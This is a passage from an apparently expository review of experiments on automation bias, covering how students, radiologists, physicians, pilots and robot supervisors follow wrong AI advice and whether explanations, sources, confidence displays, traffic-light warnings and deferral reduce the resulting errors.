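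The output of these models was also meant to persuade people, whereas a haemorrhage program that makes a mistake only displays the wrong result. The one-line hints are the closer comparison for such a program.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Most of these experiments make people choose an answer. In practice, a person can also decide that they don't know enough, and a doctor in that position might ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects that decision.

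Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask the model. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The drop was about as large when the model's advice appeared automatically.

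When nothing was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as supplying answers to questions people would otherwise have left unanswered. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

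Financial incentives reduced the problem only slightly. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. When the researchers reminded them of these stakes before every question, those who could ask the model for advice declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. They also asked for advice less often.

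Newer models answered most of these questions correctly, so the experiments don't show how often AI misleads people about films. They also don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right and answering is therefore often the better choice.

### How behaviour changes with repeated use

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, while hospital staff may use a program for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They separate four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that after a month, four groups of staff get these shares of decisions right:

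- 80% if they have never had the program
- 88% if they get it today for the first time
- 84% if they have had it all month
- 77% if they had it all month but lose it today

The immediate effect of the program is the 8-point gain for first-time users. The habituation effect is the 4-point loss as people get used to it, perhaps because they check less. Together these give the global effect, a gain of 4 points over never having the program. The skilling effect is the 3-point loss among people who had the program and now work without it, compared with people who never had it.

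A common design randomly shows the same person AI advice for some cases and not for others. The results can mislead if using the program also changes how people handle the cases without it. In the example, unassisted accuracy would drift from 80% towards 77%, making the program look more helpful than it is. Giving each person the program for all cases or none avoids this problem, but measures only the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a trial in which some people always have the program, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. They have tested this design in simulations.

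Tests of warnings have the same problem. A short experiment could find that people respond well to a new warning, but it wouldn't show whether they still do after hundreds of false alarms.

### Which causes of overtrust researchers have tested

These experiments suggest several reasons why people follow wrong advice. Researchers have varied some of these factors directly and inferred others from patterns in the results.

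| Possible cause | What researchers varied | What they only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether people had a conversation or saw a one-line hint | That smooth wording persuaded people, and not the arguments themselves |
| Detail | Whether people saw explanations or separate assessments | Why extra detail makes people agree more |
| Cost of checking | Whether answers came with sources or explanations | That people relied less on wrong answers because checking was easier |
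| Early experience | Whether the AI had been right before, and whether people got feedback | Whether people came to trust the AI or just learned how often it was right |
| Own uncertainty | Nothing directly, since researchers compared people by their stated confidence | That uncertainty itself makes people follow the AI |

The evidence on fluency is weaker than it may seem. Conversations changed more answers than hints did (42% compared with 17%), but they also contained arguments and let people ask questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel sooner that they know enough, but they didn't vary fluency. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were more likely to give in when the model flattered them. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and a model may flatter people because they are already starting to agree.

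The argument that reliance depends on how hard an answer is to check comes mainly from the review by Blanchard and colleagues. In the studies they cover, sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They argue that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may just make it feel complete. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Most of these studies recorded only whether people relied on the answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it.

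People relied on AI advice much more when they were less sure of their own answer, though this evidence is only correlational. In the first puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36% of the time when they were most confident.

Jones and colleagues' combined data suggest that confident people resist the model's advice more from knowledge than from stubbornness. Among people who started with the right answer, the estimated chance that the model would change their minds was 82% at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% confidence. Among those who started with the wrong answer, the corresponding figures were 83% and 77%.

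## Experiments with clinicians: errors, explanations and warnings

Doctors know far more about their field than students know about visual puzzles, and their mistakes at work can harm patients, so we might hope that wrong advice misleads doctors less. To test this, researchers give doctors stored cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Some experiments add an explanation or a warning to see how many of the errors caused by wrong advice it prevents.

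### How much harm wrong advice does

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a set of standard categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
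|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Dratsch proposed showing users the system's confidence as one safeguard.

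These gaps don't measure the harm exactly, because nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions. Right suggestions may have helped the radiologists, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. The radiologists may also have come to trust the system after its first ten suggestions were right, as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment did after a run of right answers.

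Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared radiologists' decisions without AI and with wrong AI results. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results, which were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. Four of the wrong results were "normal" for patients with lung cancer. The radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7% of their readings of these four X-rays without AI and 33.0% with the wrong result. The other eight were "abnormal" for patients without cancer. For these X-rays, the radiologists recommended unnecessary follow-up in 51.4% of readings without AI and 86.0% with the wrong result.

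Bernstein and colleagues also tried two changes to how the AI results appeared. Radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers instead of 33.0% when the supposed AI drew a box around the suspicious area on every X-ray it called abnormal. The missed cancers had no box, so the researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays and left more attention for these. Radiologists missed 26.7% when they believed that the patient's file would not include the AI's result, but that difference could be due to chance. With five radiologists and four cancers, each of these figures is based on only 20 readings. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

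AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a 2026 experiment with a commercial AI program. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without the program and again with it six weeks later. For cancers the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also examined these images slightly less closely.

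The program's false alarms did not do the same damage. The readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. The program showed a score beside each mark, and a low score may have helped the readers dismiss the mark, but an unmarked cancer has no score. An error predictor is therefore most needed when a program finds nothing, but Stanford's ensemble of five networks did poorly in those cases.

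### Planted errors and a reply

Training might protect doctors by teaching them that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half got advice without errors, and for the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

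Graders scored the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about 28 points. This trial also had no group without AI, so some of that loss may come from losing the help of good advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice.

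Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. If so, the trial shows the effect of bad information, not a particular tendency to trust machines too much. The design can't rule this out, because no physician received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. General warnings about AI would help if doctors trusted machines too much, but would do little if doctors simply couldn't recognise the error. An accurate warning about a particular piece of advice could help in both cases.

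A doctor can also make the same mistake as the AI without having seen its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw it and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. The second rate suggests that many of the cases were misleading in themselves. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of harm than the 55.8% rate, though it was not statistically significant.

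The doctors were still more accurate overall with the assistant. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, doctors without the assistant had no other aids, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes it.

### Right advice that doctors reject

Some doctors rely on AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment that measured dermatologists' reliance with Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios for appropriate reliance. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their answer in 86% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. A warning could prevent few errors among such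 doctors, and false alarms might make them even less willing to accept good advice.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

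Clinicians' stated trust in advice does not reliably predict whether they follow it. In a small experiment with mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Heatmaps and biased models

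An explanation could help if it showed a doctor that a model was using the wrong information. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. For each patient with acute respiratory failure, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

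| Change in accuracy, compared with no AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians could in principle have noticed the problem, but the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

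By contrast, most students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment noticed that a wolf classifier relied on snow. Those students saw ten predictions and were judging the classifier itself. The clinicians had to diagnose patients and also infer from a coloured patch of bone that the model was using the patient's age.

Heatmaps also add little when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

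### Introducing radiologists to a system's weaknesses

Another approach is to teach doctors about a system before they use it. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) compared two tutorials on an AI that detects lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. Both tutorials used example scans to show what the system could do and where it failed. One also asked the radiologists questions and corrected their answers. Half of the 20 radiologists then saw only the AI's results, while the other half also saw each nodule's size, solidity, edges and location as an explanation.

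Each radiologist assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI. After seeing its results, they changed their nodule count in 27 of the 140 assessments, their estimate of the chance of cancer in 32, and their recommended follow-up in 12. Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanations made a significant difference to these changes. Both tutorials improved the radiologists' understanding of the system, so knowing more about it didn't visibly change what they did. But because every radiologist had a tutorial, the experiment can't show whether a tutorial is better than none.

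The explanations reduced trust. Ewals and colleagues think this happened because the listed features didn't always fit the AI's estimate of cancer. The features came from two expert radiologists' manual descriptions of the nodules, so they couldn't show how the model had reached its estimate.

All 20 radiologists also saw the model's confidence in each result, which is a simple form of error prediction. A "malignant" label with high confidence was right only 38% of the time, while a "benign" label with low confidence was right 94% of the time. A radiologist who noticed only the words "high" and "low" could easily have trusted the less accurate label. Since everyone saw these figures, the experiment doesn't show whether they helped.

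### The case for written reasoning

A language model can explain its diagnosis in words, which a doctor may find easier to check than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. The study asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

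| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with written reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped them recognise when the model was wrong.

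But the first column of the table suggests another explanation. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so the group that saw the reasoning received better advice. That group received correct advice on one more case in 20 than the group that saw only a diagnosis. If the cases were equally difficult, that could account for at most 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right, the odds of a right answer with written reasoning were still about 1.7 times those with only a diagnosis. But written reasoning had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three forms or wrong in all three. Radiologists who saw written reasoning in these cases were right 94.0% of the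 time, compared with 95.8% for those who saw the list.

The second test is weak counterevidence because it shows little about whether reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. The reported percentages fit a set of eight cases, and accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the test also leaves out the cases where the model's help made the most difference.

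### The case against it

A better way to judge the safeguard is to look at how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's.

| | Model right, explanation right | Model right, explanation wrong | Model wrong, explanation right | Model wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
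| Written reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown written reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, no better than the group that saw only a diagnosis. They also followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94.0%) as when it didn't (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, its mistakes should have made them more doubtful. The reasoning looks safe mainly in comparison with the list, and the comparison with the plain diagnosis gives little reason to think it helped anyone catch errors.

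These figures have limits too. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases when it wrote out its reasoning, and the cases it got wrong differed partly between forms. The radiologists didn't give an answer before seeing the advice, so an answer that matches the advice may be a coincidence.

The list of diagnoses had the most worrying effect. In the seven cases where the model's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it 63% to 80% of the time, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those cases. Doctors often make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ready-made list of five seems complete and so discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

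The results give hospitals a reason to prefer a model that reasons before answering if that improves its answers, but they don't justify relying on doctors to find the errors by reading the reasoning. Every group of radiologists was less accurate than the language model alone, so they would have gained more from knowing which few of its answers to reject.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

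A doctor can check a source more directly than a chain of reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

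The participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But how they responded to the advice depended heavily on what they thought of its sources.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
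| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians' judgements of the sources can be used to predict errors without access to the model. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues took the majority view. The majority found no supporting source for 38 answers, 13 of which were wrong. It found support for the other 154, of which 11 were wrong. Treating a lack of support as a warning would have flagged 13 of CORA's 24 errors, with about two false alarms for each error caught. The physicians were right to pay attention to the sources, but they had almost no protection against errors that seemed well supported.

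The table doesn't prove that the sources caused this, because a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues also didn't show anyone CORA's answers without sources, so the overall gain may come from the answers alone.

### A traffic light for wrong advice

The most direct test of whether predicted errors help doctors is a second trial from Pakistan. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the first trial, three of the six pieces of advice contained planted errors, but this time both groups received them. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw two cues:

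- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to show that it makes mistakes.
- A rating of the particular piece of advice, as a number and a red, orange or green light.

According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and a program averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85% and give red, while ratings of 100%, 100% and 95% average about 98% and give orange.

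The method resembles Stanford's use of several networks to check a haemorrhage program, but one of the three raters is the same model that gives the advice. This is a weakness for ordinary errors, because a model that made a mistake may well rate it as correct. It probably mattered less in the trial, where the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 might not have made them and could have detected them. The light may therefore work better on inserted errors than on the mistakes that language models naturally make and often share.

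Physicians who saw the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could be small, but the trial is good evidence that some combination of warnings can improve doctors' decisions.

Everyone in the second group saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone. The accuracy figure may have made the physicians more careful with all the advice, which would have helped in a trial where half of it was wrong. To separate the effects, researchers would need one group that saw only the accuracy figure and another that saw only the light. A further group with randomly coloured lights would show whether the colours have to be right.

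The trial's abstract doesn't report the light's accuracy on the six cases or separate scores for right and wrong advice. Without those results, it is hard to predict what effect the cues would have in a hospital, where much less of the advice would be wrong. The table shows two invented patterns that both fit the trial's average.

| | Cues help only with wrong advice | Cues also cause doubt about right advice |
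|---|---|---|
| Effect when the advice is wrong | +15 points | +20 points |
| Effect when the advice is right | 0 points | −5 points |
| Average if half the advice is wrong, as in the trial | +7.5 points | +7.5 points |
| Average if a tenth of the advice is wrong | +1.5 points | −2.5 points |

In the second pattern, the cues do more harm than good when less than a fifth of the advice is wrong. Even in the first pattern, the average benefit in the hospital is a fifth of the benefit in the trial, though the cues might still be worthwhile if the errors they prevent are serious.

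### Hiding the outputs that are probably wrong

A system can also withhold a doubtful output and leave the decision to the doctor. The simulated tests of CoDoC assumed that doctors would then decide as if no AI were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

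The task again involved patients with acute respiratory failure, who can have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of them, or none. An AI gave a separate score for each condition, and the clinicians chose treatments. They first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the system showed all its scores. For the other 134, it replaced the doubtful scores with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. Clinicians in this group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral was not a prediction that the condition was absent.

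The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden scores. This simulates an error predictor that catches every error and whose warnings are correct 89% of the time, which is much better than any real predictor described so far.

For the conditions where the system hid a score or would have hidden one, clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong scores. Hiding the scores recovered part of this loss.

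However, clinicians who received a deferral left a patient's condition untreated significantly more often than clinicians without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients. The experiment doesn't show why clinicians undertreated. They may have concentrated on the conditions whose scores they could see, or taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was unlikely, even though they had confirmed that a missing score didn't mean this.

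Deferral can therefore change the decision it is meant to leave to the doctor. A hospital can't safely rely on decisions its doctors made before they had the system when predicting how well they will handle deferred cases.

### Time pressure and the pull of a first number

Doctors often have to estimate a quantity, and wrong advice can then shift their estimate without replacing it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

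One common way to measure the pull of advice is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it fully. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI gives 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while a study of family doctors who assessed cancer risk with AI found a weight of about 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate did.

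The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but inaccurate advice also led them to replace their own accurate estimates with wrong ones, at a rate of about 7%. This seems far lower than the rates in other experiments, partly because such rates depend on what researchers divide by. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians abandoned a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, which is 35% of the 48 cases where it could have happened but only 2% of all 736 decisions.

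Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the pathologists moved closer to the AI's estimate. Pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their estimates without it. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

A warning is meant to make a doctor take a second look, which is hardest when time is short. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and the sessions planned in the second trial's registration were about the same length. Neither trial shows whether a red light still leads doctors to check carefully when they have only a minute or two.

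## Simulator experiments with pilots, robot supervisors and control-room operators

A doctor who sees a red light can usually put the case aside for a few minutes, but a pilot whose plane starts to stall near the ground has only seconds to decide whether to believe the warning, and must keep flying meanwhile. Pilots, robot supervisors and plant operators also control something continuously, so they often see quickly whether a response is working and can change it. A warning about the automation competes for their attention with other alarms, some more urgent.

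*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes an early experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had far lower response rates than those who relied on the flight instruments alone.

The form of a warning matters more when people are busy. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes a 1988 experiment in which Sorkin and colleagues had people do a tracking task while monitoring for signals. Some had an alarm that was either on or off, while others had a graded alarm that showed how likely the signal was to be real. People with the graded alarm did better and divided their attention more sensibly between the two tasks.

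### Wrong advice about ice

Ice can stall a plane's wing or its tailplane, the small wing at the back. The pilot pushes the control column forward for a wing stall and pulls it back for a tailplane stall, so an aid that misjudges where the ice is can lead the pilot to make the problem worse.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder tested an icing aid with 27 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced plane. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and not at all in four. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display showing what to do about it. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

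Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues don't specify whether these figures combine the two displays, but they report that with either display, inaccurate information made pilots do worse than having no aid.

These rates give an overall stall rate of about 39% for an aid that is right 70% of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. If the stall rates for right and wrong advice stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it.

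Wrong advice did more harm on the command display. A plausible reason is that a pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and may then notice that the reported location doesn't fit the plane's behavior. Bragg and colleagues suggest command displays for urgent problems such as a stall, and status displays when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But a stall close to the ground is urgent and a wrong response can be fatal, so their suggestion doesn't settle which display to use there.

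### A confidence display for the icing aid

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether pilots would handle a decision aid's wrong advice better if they knew how confident the aid was. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and respond to ice. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70% according to Spain. The other 15 saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, which Spain says moved between 89%, 50% and 25%.

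The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Spain adds that the other group tended to follow the aid's recommendations too often, while those with the display matched their compliance better to the aid's confidence. The study's abstract doesn't give the stall rates, so it doesn't show how large the benefit was.

It is also unclear whether the network computed the confidence figures or the researchers scripted them. The use of only three values suggests a script, as does the aid's 30% error rate, which looks deliberate. In computer simulations that Bragg and colleagues report, a network that estimated the severity of icing was rarely far off, even without its most useful sensor data, though locating ice is a different task. If the researchers scripted the confidence figures, the experiment shows how pilots use them but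 not whether a real system could supply them. A real system would need to report lower confidence in conditions that resemble icing, such as long waves in the air whose downdraughts slow a plane in a similar way.

An invented example shows how much the display could help with the pilot's first response. Suppose there is ice on each of 100 approaches, and the pilot has to choose between the wing response and the tailplane response. The display correctly gives the aid's chance of being right as 89% on 63 approaches, 50% on 20 and 25% on 17. A pilot who always follows the aid makes the right choice about 70 times. A pilot who follows it except when the display shows 25%, and then does the opposite, is right about 79 times.

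The pilots could also correct a wrong first response. Those with the updated display were more likely to reverse it when it didn't produce the desired result. Low confidence may have made them more willing to trust what they saw the plane doing, and a pilot who reverses in time can avoid a stall. The doctors in the experiments on stored cases couldn't correct themselves this way, because they saw no effect on a patient.

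McGuirl and Sarter concluded that the display improved the pilots' trust calibration, or how well their trust matched the aid's reliability. Spain objects that they measured compliance, which is a behaviour, and inferred trust from it. This is a fair criticism of the claim about trust, but it matters less for safety, because whether an aircraft stalls depends on what its pilots do.

Spain's own experiment is a better reason for caution. In it, 115 people searched simulated radar images for hidden military targets, with advice from a system that displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. A low figure can be useful because it can mean that a target is probably absent. But Spain's data suggest that people took the figure as a sign of how competent the system was, and so trusted it inappropriately when confidence was low. Participants also reported more targets that weren't there as the system's confidence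 rose. A display therefore has to make clear what its percentage refers to.

### How a robot turns simulated runs into a phrase

A robot that plans its own route can estimate its chance of success before it sets off. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call this kind of estimate machine self-confidence and divide it into five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning method, the validity of the robot's model of the world, the fit between its goals and the user's intentions, and its past experience. They worked out detailed methods for the first two.

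Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested the first factor with people. Their simulated robot had to cross a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide. It lost 1 point for each move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. Debris could knock it into a neighbouring square at random. The robot's report came from these steps:

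1. A planning program works out the best move from every square.
2. The robot simulates 100 runs with this plan and records the total points from each.
3. It compares the runs with a threshold that the user sets, which was zero in the experiment. U is the sum of all the positive totals divided by 100, and L is the size of the sum of all the negative totals divided by 100.
4. It converts the ratio of U to L into an outcome score between −1 and +1.
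5. It translates the score into one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good", and displays a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

The conversion formula printed in the paper can't produce all five phrases, so it probably contains a mistake. A simple version that fits the description is:

score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The table shows what the supervisor would see under this version of the formula if a successful run takes 30 moves, earning 70 points, and a failed run ends in a crater after 20 moves, earning −120.

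| Simulated runs that reach the goal | U | L | Score | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 66.5 | 6 | 0.83 | Very good |
| 80 of 100 | 56 | 24 | 0.40 | Good |
| 60 of 100 | 42 | 48 | −0.07 | Fair |
| 40 of 100 | 28 | 72 | −0.44 | Bad |
| 10 of 100 | 7 | 108 | −0.88 | Very bad |

In this example, the phrase "good" covers 75 to 92 successes in 100, so a supervisor can't use it to tell a robot that fails one time in four from one that fails one time in twelve. The score also takes into account how many points the robot stands to gain or lose, so it isn't a probability of success.

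The robot is a black box to the supervisor, who sees only the phrase it displays. The method itself is not black-box, because it uses the robot's own planning model, which an outsider usually doesn't have. It also differs from the forest drone's separate predictor, which learned from past errors. The simulated runs share any mistake in the planning model. If the model leaves out a crater, all 100 runs may cross it safely, and the robot will display "very good". The factor covering the model's validity is meant to address this, but it is one of the three that still lack a detailed method.

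### What supervisors did with the robot's reports

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online. For each task, participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort, and they could switch drivers at any time. They saw only the robot's immediate surroundings and the squares it had already explored. For some participants the robot displayed the computed phrase, and for others it displayed a random one. Everyone also did some tasks without a report. Separately, the researchers gave some participants a robot that followed its plan and others one that moved at random about half the time.

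Teams failed significantly less often with computed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report an association strength of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic implies about 0.15, which is small. Participants also aborted more tasks with a report, so some avoided failures became aborted missions instead of successes.

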